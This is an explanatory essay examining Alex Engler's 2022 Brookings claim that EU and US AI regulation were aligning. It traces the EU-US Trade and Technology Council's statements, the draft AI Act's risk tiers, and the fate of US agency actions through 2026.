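# Alex Engler's 2022 argument that the EU and US were starting to align on AI regulation

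## What did Engler argue in February 2022?

On 1 February 2022 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a short commentary by Alex Engler called *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*. Engler argued that the Biden administration had begun to take a more active approach to artificial intelligence (AI), through both federal agencies' actions and its hiring, and that this brought the United States closer to the European Union, which was then negotiating a general law on AI. He wrote that the administration's outlook was closer to the EU's goals "than many seem to realize". "Alignment" here means agreement between governments' rules, not the AI research goal of making AI systems act as people intend.

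Engler was a Brookings fellow who studied how governments deal with AI. He also taught AI policy at Georgetown University and worked on the EU's AI law in Berlin and Brussels on a Fulbright scholarship, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's biographical note *Alex C. Engler*. He later went into government, first as assistant director of AI policy at the White House science office and then as director for democracy and technology at the National Security Council. He is now executive director of a center at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025).

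### The draft AI Act, the American agencies and the council

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the Brookings policy brief *The European Union AI Act*, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) call it the first attempt anywhere to regulate AI "horizontally", with one law across all sectors. The Commission took a risk-based approach, sorting uses of AI into four tiers, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm.

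| Tier | Examples | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by governments | A ban |
| High risk | Hiring and admissions software, medical devices | Detailed requirements, with a check that the system meets them |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Disclosure |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No new duties |

Most of the Act's requirements apply to the high-risk tier. Under the Commission's draft, an outside body would check AI that forms a safety component of a product such as a car or a medical device, while makers of stand-alone software, such as hiring tools, would check their own work. According to Meltzer and Tielemans, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagreed about this, with Brando Benifei doubting that self-assessment would protect people well enough and Dragoș Tudorache worrying about the burden on companies. The definition of AI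 was also unsettled. In November 2021 the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, proposed narrowing it to machine learning. Engler was therefore comparing the United States with a draft law whose final contents nobody yet knew.

The United States had no equivalent bill under negotiation between its executive and legislature. It relied on sectoral regulation, in which existing agencies apply existing law, each in its own field. In his 2023 paper *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, Engler called the American approach "highly distributed across federal agencies". Such a system needs no official list of high-risk uses. A use of AI comes under oversight if an existing statute covers it and the agency in charge decides to act.

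The EU and US had recently created a forum for officials to discuss these issues, the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). President Biden, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and European Council President Charles Michel launched it at a summit in June 2021. It first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Establish Common Principles to Update the Rules for the 21st Century* (2021). Three American cabinet-level officials and two executive vice presidents of the Commission chaired the meeting. The *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) gives the TTC's purpose as to "coordinate approaches to key global technology, economic, and trade issues" and to deepen trade. The TTC had no power to make law on either side.

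### What two governments can agree on

Engler's title leaves open what exactly was starting to align. Regulatory alignment can mean at least three things:

1. *Aims and principles*: both governments say they want the same outcome, for instance that hiring software should not discriminate.
2. *Uses covered*: both have rules, or at least an agency at work, for the same uses of AI.
3. *Binding duties and powers*: both require the same things of companies, and both can punish a company that fails to do them.

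Engler doesn't draw this distinction himself, and his article moves between the three without marking the change. The distinction matters because governments can agree on many aims without agreeing on any duties. Suppose both governments condemn discriminatory hiring software and each puts an agency in charge of it. One may still require tests and paperwork before anyone sells the software, while the other waits for a rejected applicant to complain. A company that sells in both markets would find little alignment in what it has to do.

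### The argument, step by step

Engler started from the way companies build AI. A firm can host a system in one country and serve customers anywhere with an internet connection. A team elsewhere can retrain the model on its own data for a new purpose. Physical products around the world can share data that changes how their AI models work. Governments were also writing rules quickly. At least 60 countries had adopted some kind of AI policy since 2017, a figure that also appears in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), which Engler co-wrote. If those rules conflict, a system runs into the conflict at every stage of development that crosses a border. Engler added that this complexity is no excuse for going without protections. He wanted both "meaningful governmental oversight" and working global supply chains.

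Engler then noted that AI's prominent place at the Pittsburgh meeting was "by no means guaranteed", because the two sides had been dealing with semiconductors, investment screening and export controls for far longer. After the meeting, officials described a shared risk-based approach and a shared opposition to extreme forms of social scoring by governments. Engler inferred from the timing that the EU's own activity, above all the draft AI Act, had "likely" pushed AI onto the agenda.

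Engler based his argument mostly on developments in the US. He listed recent steps by the agencies responsible for consumer protection, housing, employment and finance, along with a risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was preparing. Together, he wrote, these were "starting to look a bit like" the EU's view of high-risk AI. He mostly meant that the US and EU were covering similar uses of AI, including hiring and credit. He did not say that American companies faced the duties that the AI Act would impose.

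Engler suggested that the United States might start overseeing AI in practice before the EU did. He compared the AI Act to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators had by then fined Amazon €746 million and WhatsApp €225 million under the GDPR, but most of the significant penalties had come two years after the law took effect and four years after its passage. On a similar timetable, the AI Act would produce little oversight for years, and American agencies could act in the meantime. This is a fair point about the EU, but it assumes that the American measures would move quickly from announcement to enforcement. Several of them were inquiries or initiatives that had barely begun.

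Engler also saw signs of alignment in the appointment of people known for their work on the harms of AI to the Federal Trade Commission and the White House science office. He found further support outside AI regulation. A bill newly introduced in the US Senate, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have let approved university researchers work with online platforms' raw data, much like a core provision of the EU's proposed Digital Services Act. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, had also spoken of a "lot of alignment" between the two governments after Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition and the choice of Lina Khan to lead the Federal Trade Commission. The evidence from outside AI regulation is weaker, because Vestager was responding to competition policy and a bill that has only been introduced shows little more than what its sponsors want, but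 it does fit a claim about shared aims.

Engler therefore recommended that the EU and US cooperate while their rules were still taking shape, beginning with modest steps such as a common definition of AI. This recommendation depends on the two sides having enough common ground to build on but still having differences to resolve.

### The caveat, and the 2009 study behind it

Engler's argument was more cautious than his title. He wrote that the EU and US shared an ambition to protect citizens from the harms of AI, but that this ambition "does not make consistent regulations especially likely". AI rules would contain many technical definitions and even mathematical formulas, and each could lead to what he called "honest disagreement". By May, Meltzer and Tielemans could already point to examples in a brief for which they thanked Engler for comments. The draft AI Act's four risk tiers might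 have no counterpart in the American approach. American officials also wanted any assessment to count how far an AI system improves on existing risks, which the draft did not explicitly address.

Engler cited "a 2009 analysis" as evidence that good intentions may not be enough. It had documented thousands of regulatory divergences and non-tariff barriers to trade between the EU and the US. He did not name it in his text, but judging by the date, subject and wording, it is almost certainly the study of non-tariff measures that Ecorys, a Dutch consultancy, led for the European Commission and completed in December 2009. Non-tariff measures are rules and procedures, other than customs duties and quotas, that make it harder to sell abroad, such as a second safety test or a different standard for headlights. Francois, Berden and colleagues, who wrote the study, explained in *Non-Tariff Measures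 in EU-US Trade and Investment* (2013) that its goal was to show that such measures and divergences exist, how large they are and what reducing them would be worth.

The study's main results are estimates of cost, not the catalogue that Engler's phrase suggests. The researchers combined expert reviews of each sector with a business survey that drew 5,500 responses from American and European firms in 23 sectors, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report on the future of EU-US trade relations* (2013). Firms rated the other side's market from 0, entirely free, to 100, closed by non-tariff measures. For goods, the researchers converted each sector's average score to a logarithmic scale, as ln(1 + 0.01 × score), and used it in a gravity equation, a statistical model of how trade between two countries depends on the size of their economies and the distance between them. From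 this they estimated how much trade the barriers suppressed, and converted that into an equivalent tariff. For European cars sold in the United States, the equivalent tariff was 26.8 percent, when the actual tariff was about 2.5 percent.

The study also estimated that removing every such barrier would add 2.5 to 3 percent to GDP, according to an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The researchers judged only about half of the barriers "actionable", meaning that policy could realistically remove them or soften their effect. Removing those would have added 0.7 percent to the EU's GDP, or $158 billion a year, and 0.3 percent to US GDP, or $53 billion. European exporters faced higher barriers than US exporters in 16 of the 23 sectors, according to WATTAgNet's *U.S. Found to Have Higher Non-Tariff Trade Barriers Than Does EU*, a trade-press summary.

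The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2014) objected that Ecorys's method gives a single average for each sector, however varied its products, and relies on firms' perceptions of how restrictive a market is. It also objected that Ecorys had merged two kinds of cost. Some barriers, such as a repeated inspection, add a cost to every shipment. A difference between two sets of rules may instead cost a company a lot once, when it adapts its product, and little afterwards. By treating both as a cost on every sale, the study may have overestimated the cost of divergence. This could matter more for AI than for cars, because a developer who has adapted software to a second set of rules can sell any number of copies.

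Even so, the study supports Engler's point that the EU and US had long regulated the same things differently. Berden and Francois, who co-wrote it, later explained why such differences persist. In *Quantifying Non-Tariff Measures for TTIP* (2015), they observe that regulatory barriers, unlike tariffs, are generally by-products of other goals, such as consumer safety or environmental protection. A government will therefore trade away a safety rule less readily than a tariff.

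Engler added that efforts to bring these policies together after 2009 had "gone quite poorly". The largest was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement. Negotiations began in 2013 and stopped in 2016 without an agreement. According to the Cato Institute essay, American negotiators wanted the EU to change how it makes rules, with more notice and more chance for outsiders to comment on drafts, while the Europeans wanted to reconcile the rules themselves, sector by sector.

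Engler concluded that "preventing the incoherence might be the best approach". The lesson is sensible, but the idea was not new. Ahearn's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (2009), a report for the US Congress, describes various earlier government-to-government efforts both to dismantle existing barriers and to keep new ones from emerging. The record that Engler cited against repairing old divergences is therefore also some evidence against trying to prevent new ones. The timing was better for AI in 2022, though, because neither side had much to undo.

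### Why he wanted consistent rules

Engler gave two reasons for wanting consistent regulation. It would lower trade barriers for companies that build and sell AI across the Atlantic. It would also help enforcement, because if several governments enforce similar rules, one of them is more likely to catch the worst offenses, at least those of international businesses. Shared priorities also help researchers and civil society groups on both sides decide where to look, so that an investigation in one place is useful in the other.

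The two reasons for alignment, trade and enforcement, require different kinds of it. For trade, the details of binding duties matter, because a developer saves money only if one set of tests and documents satisfies both governments, or if each accepts the other's checks. Enforcement leaves more room for differences. An American agency and a European one can work from quite different statutes and still both pursue a company whose hiring software discriminates, provided that both statutes cover the use and both agencies have the power to act. Common principles alone would secure neither benefit, and they were most of what the two governments had jointly put in writing when Engler made his argument.

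## How much did the two governments agree on in the Trade and Technology Council?

Officials in Pittsburgh had reported a consensus on a risk-based approach and on prohibiting extreme social scoring by governments. Social scoring means rating people on their behavior and treating them better or worse according to the score. Engler's Brookings commentary cited, for this consensus, Annex III of the meeting's joint statement, the TTC's first statement on AI. The AI Act's own Annex III is an unrelated list of high-risk uses.

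Annex III supports Engler's claim that the two governments shared aims, but its wording is weaker than "consensus" suggests. In the text that the White House published, the two governments held that rules should be "based on, and proportionate to the risks posed by" different uses of AI, which amounts to a risk-based approach. The term "risk-based" appears in the annex only once, where the United States "notes" the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The EU in turn "notes" NIST's planned risk management framework and some American projects on trustworthy AI. To "note" something in a diplomatic text is to acknowledge it without endorsing it, so neither government accepted any part of the other's approach as a model for its own.

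The two governments said they were "opposed to" social scoring systems that violate rights and were concerned that authoritarian governments were trying them out, but they did not promise a ban. The draft AI Act did contain one, so "prohibiting" describes the EU's own bill better than the joint text. Social scoring was also easy to oppose, because neither government had to change anything at home to sign the statement. Hamilton (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Transatlantic Leadership Network, took the passage to be aimed at China.

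Under the general part of the Pittsburgh statement, cooperation in the TTC was to be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side and to respect their different legal systems. Even a firmer text on AI would therefore have left both governments free to regulate as they liked.

Engler's reading was common, though. DIGITALEUROPE's *Nine key takeaways from the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2021), which the technology industry association published the day after the meeting, also listed a risk-based approach among the commitments. Engler was also reporting what officials said, which may well have suggested more agreement than what they signed.

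### What changed between the draft and the final text

On 15 September 2021, two weeks before the meeting, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent national delegations *Points for an EU-US statement on AI* (Council of the European Union, 2021), a working draft of the AI statement.

| Subject | Working draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The two sides "agree on a risk-based approach to AI", so rules should be proportionate to risk | Rules should be proportionate to risk |
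| The draft AI Act | The US "notes with interest" the Commission's "important steps" | The US "notes" the proposal |
| American measures | A blank for steps by US agencies | NIST's framework and projects under the National AI Initiative |
| Principles | Seven common principles, to apply in both jurisdictions | A wish to develop a "mutual understanding" of principles |
| Biometric identification | A common toolkit for evaluating its use, including facial recognition | Nothing |
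| Tools to measure accuracy and bias | The two sides "agree to discuss" them | The two sides "intend to discuss" them |
| Privacy-enhancing technology | Nothing | Possible cooperation |
| AI and jobs | Nothing | A joint economic study of employment and wages |

The word "agree" occurs four times in the draft but not in Annex III. Two of the changes affected substance as well as tone. The draft's seven principles, from human oversight to accountability, are those the Commission's expert group published in its 2019 ethics guidelines. If that passage had stayed in, the United States would have accepted an EU list as applying to AI on American soil. Instead, the two sides fell back on AI principles they had both already endorsed, those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

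The biometric toolkit was the draft's only plan for joint work on a particular use of AI. The EU was also about to legislate on that use. According to Hamilton, the draft AI Act would have required police to get a court order for live facial recognition in public places. Without the toolkit, the areas of cooperation in Annex III are measurement, research and economics.

For American measures, the negotiators listed a framework that would be voluntary for companies and a set of government projects. They did not name the agencies responsible for consumer protection, housing or finance. This matters for Engler's argument because the statement mentions none of the agency actions on which he would base most of his case four months later.

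The draft was a working text that the EU side was showing to its own member states. It does not show whether American officials had accepted any of it, or which side asked for which change, so it should not be read as a deal from which the Americans then retreated. Negotiators routinely soften opening drafts. The comparison suggests only that the two governments could agree on less than the EU side had thought worth proposing.

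### One phrase for two designs

The main objection to treating "risk-based" as common ground appears in Hamilton's March 2022 brief. Hamilton was not writing against Engler, whom he thanked for a background paper, and he agreed that policymakers on both sides supported a risk-based approach. But the EU was regulating all industries with one law, while the US was regulating industry by industry. The US also stressed innovation, research funding and light-touch regulation, while the EU stressed risk management and trust.

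Both governments can truthfully call their methods risk-based, since both match the effort to the risk, but the methods work differently. Under the EU's design, legislators decide in advance that software used to decide who gets a loan is high-risk, and every developer then has to meet the same requirements before selling it. In the US, a financial regulator applies existing lending laws and gives the software more or less attention depending on the harm the regulator expects. A lender that has satisfied one government's requirements still has to do all the work for the other's.

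Engler never claimed that the designs matched, and he warned that a shared ambition did not make consistent rules especially likely. He also expected existing regulators in the EU's member states to do much of the enforcement of the AI Act. If so, specialists in banking or medical devices would oversee AI on both sides of the Atlantic, though those in Europe would apply a single law. That would narrow the gap Hamilton describes, at least in daily practice.

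The reply defends Engler's argument but also weakens it, because if two such different systems both count as risk-based, agreement on the phrase is poor evidence that companies' duties will converge. Hamilton expected the real test to come when officials moved on to "legal definitions and metrics for risk management requirements", and the TTC soon reached that stage.

In December 2022 the two governments issued a plan for joint technical work, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). They wrote that both were pursuing risk-based approaches, but conceded that they "may have different views" on who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and the right balance between regulation and voluntary measures. The last item is missing from the 7 November version, reproduced in the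 Council of the European Union's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022), so the negotiators added the largest difference between the two systems in the final weeks of drafting and left it unresolved.

### What became of Engler's proposals

Engler had made seven suggestions for cooperation, starting with steps he thought easy and ending with the most ambitious.

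| Proposal | Outcome by April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Common definitions of AI | Done, in two editions |
| Exchanges between standards bodies | Done in part, between governments |
| Contact between sector regulators | No arrangement for AI |
| A central office on each side to coordinate AI rules | Not created |
| Common criteria for auditing AI systems | Preparatory work only |
| Joint regulatory sandboxes, where developers test new systems under supervision | Not created |
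| Pooled data from online platforms for researchers | Work on access, but no pooling |

The items that moved forward show what kind of cooperation both governments would accept, but not how much influence Engler had. When they met in Pittsburgh, four months before his article, the governments had already assigned the TTC's working groups to share information on AI standards and improve researchers' access to platform data. Others were making the same suggestions as Engler, including Hamilton, who also recommended shared definitions and joint sandboxes because he thought they would keep the two sides' AI rules from diverging.

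Most of the work was done under the Joint Roadmap, which the governments announced at their second ministerial meeting, near Paris in May 2022, and published around the third, in College Park, Maryland, that December. It set up three groups of experts, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. The groups were to build a public collection of metrics for trustworthy AI, keep a running record of known and emerging risks based partly on reported incidents, and develop tests that both sides could use. The negotiators kept this work separate from lawmaking. They wrote that including a metric in the collection "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". According to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials also told outside groups that both sides would keep full autonomy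 and that the TTC "will not produce standards".

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2023, covers 65 terms. For each term, the experts looked for an EU definition and an American one, then chose between them or merged them. For "profiling", they entered the GDPR's wording as both the EU and the American definition. For "bias", they combined a text by the EU's expert group with one from a software toolkit's glossary and defined it as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes.

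But the experts left out any term that legislators on either side were still defining, so as not to interfere. The first edition therefore lacks some of the most important terms, including "AI system", which determines which products an AI law covers. An entry for that term would have been the closest thing to the common definition that Engler had put first on his list.

*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) urged the experts to be even more cautious, warning that definitions agreed in the TTC could pre-empt lawmakers. If officials defined "bias" too narrowly, for instance, the term might miss kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. This is a serious objection to Engler's plan of aligning early, because settling a definition before the legislation does the most to prevent divergence but also leaves legislators the least to decide.

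The experts filled the gap in a second edition, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council released in April 2024 with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This is real agreement, and the AI Act uses nearly the same language. Engler had hoped that shared definitions would help shape the Act, but the European Parliament had approved it in March, before this one was released. The experts took their definition of "deep fake" from the Act.

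They also reported that 24 of the original 65 terms had drawn no comment in a public consultation, and called this evidence of an emerging consensus. But the consultation received only 34 contributions, so the lack of comment may equally mean that nobody thought those terms worth commenting on.

The governments made less progress on the other proposals. They created a channel in 2022 for voluntarily sharing information about work in international standards bodies. The experts defined "auditability" as a system's ability to undergo an assessment of its algorithms, data and design, but they did not settle what an auditor should check or what result would count as a pass. The two sides issued principles on researchers' access to platform data in 2023 and a report on the available routes in 2024. Engler had suggested going further by letting researchers study data from both continents together.

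Joint sandboxes got nowhere. They appear in the Roadmap only as something the EU planned to encourage at home.

The work that moved forward did not require any regulator to change what it did. Frances Burwell, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had already seen this across the TTC's digital agenda in December 2022. In *Chasing Transatlantic Alignment on Digital Issues*, Burwell (2022) found alignment only in areas where "impacts on domestic regulation are small". She was otherwise fairly positive about AI, where she saw "a real alignment" and observed that American official statements had come to sound much like European ones over the previous six months. But she called the joint work "nitty gritty foundational steps" and pointed out that the EU was passing binding rules while the US relied on guidelines without the force of law. Jeanmaire (2023) reached a similar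 view a month later in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, describing the TTC as an important place for coordination whose non-binding nature limited its effect.

Timing may explain part of this record. Until the AI Act entered into force in 2024, nobody had the job of enforcing it, so American agencies had few European counterparts to coordinate with on AI. The lack of a joint sandbox by then does not prove that the governments would never have wanted one.

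### The last meeting and the end of the council

The sixth ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the two governments reaffirmed their commitment to a "risk-based approach" to AI, a phrase that had dropped out of the Pittsburgh draft. They described the Roadmap as essential to minimizing divergence between their rules, though only "as appropriate".

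The main new step on AI was a dialogue between the Commission's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. This was the closest the TTC came to the contact between regulators that Engler wanted, but the American institute had no regulatory power, while the AI Office would enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The dialogue also didn't include the agencies that oversee hiring, lending or housing.

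With elections coming on both sides, the governments said at Leuven that they would spend the rest of 2024 asking companies, unions and other outside groups about the TTC's future. They held no further ministerial meetings. On the European Commission's *Working Group 1* page, an online community for people who followed the TTC's work on standards, the officials in charge describe the council as a forum that ran from 2021 to 2024 and call the format "no longer active". The community is due to close on 30 September 2026. Engler had meant common audit criteria to come only after the easier steps had proved fruitful, and he considered joint sandboxes more ambitious still, but the council stopped meeting before the two governments got to either.

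## Did the US agency actions resemble the EU's rules for high-risk AI?

The US agency actions only partly resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Engler listed five recent actions and two older lines of work, which overlapped with the draft AI Act's high-risk category on hiring, credit, medical devices and vehicles. But in February 2022 most of them put no new duty on any company, and the second Trump administration has since withdrawn or reversed much of what they led to.

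| Action | Legal force in early 2022 | High-risk in the April 2021 proposal? | What followed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): blog post and rulemaking | None; a rule was under consideration | No matching entry | A request for comments in August 2022 | No rule; missing from an August 2026 agenda |
| Housing department: discrimination rule | Proposal only; the 2013 rule still applied | Housing not listed | Final rule in 2023 | In force in August 2026, but with removal proposed |
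| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC): hiring initiative | None of its own; civil rights law applied | Yes, hiring | Guidance in 2022 and 2023 | Guidance removed in 2025 |
| Five financial regulators: inquiry | None; a request for information | Yes, creditworthiness | Apparently no joint rule | Older lending law still applies |
| NIST: risk management framework | None; voluntary and unfinished | No, a method and not a use | Publication in January 2023 | Voluntary; White House ordered revisions in 2025 |
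| Food and Drug Administration: medical devices | Binding review under older law | Yes, as regulated products | Guidance on updating AI models | Binding review continues |
| Transportation department: vehicles | Binding safety standards, with plans to loosen them | Yes, through vehicle-safety law | Looser standards for driverless vehicles | Crash reporting eased in 2025 |

Both lists of uses include hiring and credit, but they match less well on other uses. The EU's list, as Engler set it out in his 2023 Brookings paper, also included law enforcement, border control, the courts and access to education, none of which his American list covered. The American list included housing, which the EU's did not. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive conduct across most of the economy, so its work doesn't correspond to any single high-risk use.

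### Inquiries, proposals and guidance

Engler somewhat overstated the FTC's progress when he wrote that it had "started a rulemaking process" on AI discrimination, fraud and misuse of data. In December 2021 the agency had said only that it was considering a rule, according to *FTC Signals It May Conduct Privacy, AI, & Civil Rights Rulemaking* (2021), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The formal process began in August 2022, six months after Engler's article, with the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*. Despite its title, this was a request for comments on whether to make a rule at all.

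The FTC never proposed such a rule. Its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule among rulemakings likely to affect small businesses, but its *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 left the rule off that list. The agency does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. In January 2026, though, the FTC's head of consumer protection said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The agency also deleted some AI blog posts from Lina Khan's time as chair, as Common Dreams reported, although the post that Engler cited probably predates her tenure.

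The FTC has since begun to use the same powers for the opposite purpose. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a company that alters an AI system's accurate outputs to avoid unequal results between groups could be deceiving its customers. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says that obeying a state law that pushes companies to do this, such as Colorado's AI Act, would be no defense. The agency took comments until 31 July, according to the law firm Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) also announced that the agency was rescinding its 2023 policy on biometric technology, partly because companies feared that regulators would find their products had a "disparate impact".

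Most of the US agency actions involved disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group much more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended that. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a test for such cases into its rules in 2013. Engler credited the Biden administration with starting to reverse a Trump-era rule that "effectively shielded housing-related algorithms" from discrimination claims. But a court had blocked that 2020 rule before it took effect (HUD, 2023), so the 2013 test had applied all along. HUD proposed formally restoring the test in June 2021, and the restoration took effect in May 2023.

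The housing action was the only one of the five recent actions Engler listed that ended in a binding regulation. The regulation's test applies to any housing practice, whether or not a landlord or lender uses software, and it requires nothing of developers before they sell their software.

In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the rule and leaving disparate impact in housing to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) extended the plan to its separate rules for organizations it funds and opened 60 more days of comments on that part. HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The rule was still law when HUD issued the August notice, but the agency had little interest in using it.

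The EEOC (2021) described its initiative as a way to make hiring software comply with the federal civil rights laws against job discrimination that it already enforced. It issued guidance on disability in May 2022 and on race, sex and other protected traits in May 2023. The agency removed both documents from its website in early 2025, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The National Law Review found that the link to the initiative's page no longer worked either.

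In finance, five regulators asked banks and others for information about how they used AI. One of the five, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit even if an AI system made the decision, but that duty came from older law.

NIST's framework comes closer to the AI Act in content. It offers advice on managing risk throughout an AI system's life, and the draft Act would have required makers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system. A company could ignore NIST's advice without penalty, but the framework can still be useful. Engler pointed out in 2023 that companies had widely adopted NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, usually in part. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI framework.

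The Food and Drug Administration's work, the oldest on the list, most closely matched the EU's approach. The agency reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and by 2019 it was already adapting that process to machine learning. The draft AI Act would likewise have kept medical devices in their existing approval process and added AI requirements. Engler mentioned the agency's work only as background to the Biden administration's faster pace, so this resemblance was not evidence of a recent shift. The Transportation Department's plan for automated vehicles, from the last days of the first Trump administration, fit his argument less well because, as Engler himself wrote in 2023, it sought to remove requirements.

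### A résumé screener sold in both markets

Suppose a company with customers in Germany and Ohio sells software that reads résumés and decides which applicants get an interview. Hiring was on both governments' lists, so Engler's comparison should work well here.

Under the draft AI Act, most of the company's duties would have come before its first European sale. It would have had to:

- set up a risk management system;
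- check its training data for quality and possible bias;
- write technical documentation and build in record-keeping;
- design the tool so that a person could oversee it;
- meet standards of accuracy and robustness.

The company would then have assessed its own compliance, declared that the tool met the requirements and registered it in a public EU database. Fines could have reached 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A regulator could have punished the company for missing paperwork even if the tool had treated every applicant fairly.

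In Ohio the company could have started selling immediately. Federal law had no register of hiring software and did not generally require testing before sale. The main constraint was Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress later added it to the statute, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

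Suppose the tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women who apply for a job. Under federal guidelines from 1978, the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.7 (42 percent divided by 60 percent), and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it measures something related to the job and is consistent with business necessity. Even then, rejected applicants can win if they show that the employer refused an equally useful method that would have excluded fewer women.

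The legal risk falls mainly on the employer, who is liable even for unintended bias, as the law firm Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* explains. The maker also faces some risk. In 2024 a federal judge allowed a case against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, to go ahead on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. But this liability still arises from what a tool has done to applicants. Testing a tool before sale can reduce the maker's risk, but it isn't a legal condition of selling the tool.

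The EU's anti-discrimination directives already forbade "indirect discrimination", which works much like disparate impact, and they covered employers who use software. The AI Act would add duties for the software's maker. The EEOC's initiative therefore resembled the EU's older equality law more than the AI Act.

The US side of the example has also changed since 2022. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC told its offices to close, by the end of the month, any charges based only on disparate impact and to send the applicants letters allowing them to sue on their own, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In October a former Amazon driver sued the EEOC, which had closed the driver's charge. Seyfarth expects the agency to have more trouble challenging hiring algorithms, because a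 tool that looks neutral seldom leaves evidence of bias other than statistics.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, as the EEOC interprets and applies them, are unconstitutional. In the Justice Department's view, the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into discriminating by race themselves. The same reasoning applies to the résumé screener. A nervous employer might ask the maker to adjust scores until enough women pass, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. This is a serious objection to adjusting scores by group, but a much weaker one to removing a bad criterion, such as a penalty for career breaks that has nothing to do with the job.

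The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The women in the example could still sue, but probably without the agency's help. The EEOC also planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

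The draft AI Act took nearly the opposite view of correcting bias. It told makers to check their data for possible bias and let them process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct it. In 2022 the EU and the US imposed different duties for the same use, but by 2026 the US was moving toward treating one way of meeting the European duty as a possible offense. If the FTC adopts its proposed statement, a company that adjusts its tool's results to satisfy European regulators may have to be careful about what it tells American customers.

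### Did the United States lead in practice?

Engler based his forecast that the US "may find itself leading in many practical areas of AI regulation" on the two-year lag he saw between the GDPR's start and most of its large fines. The GDPR applied from May 2018, but the fines he gave as examples, on Amazon and WhatsApp, both came in 2021, more than two years later.

Engler was right about the delay, and if anything too optimistic. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans applied from February 2025. The duties for high-risk AI were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If large fines again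 lag by two years, the first ones for hiring software would come around the end of 2029, almost eight years after his article.

American agencies did bring cases in the meantime:

- In May 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.
- In June 2022 the Justice Department settled with Meta over algorithms that, it alleged, used traits such as race and sex in deciding who saw housing advertisements.
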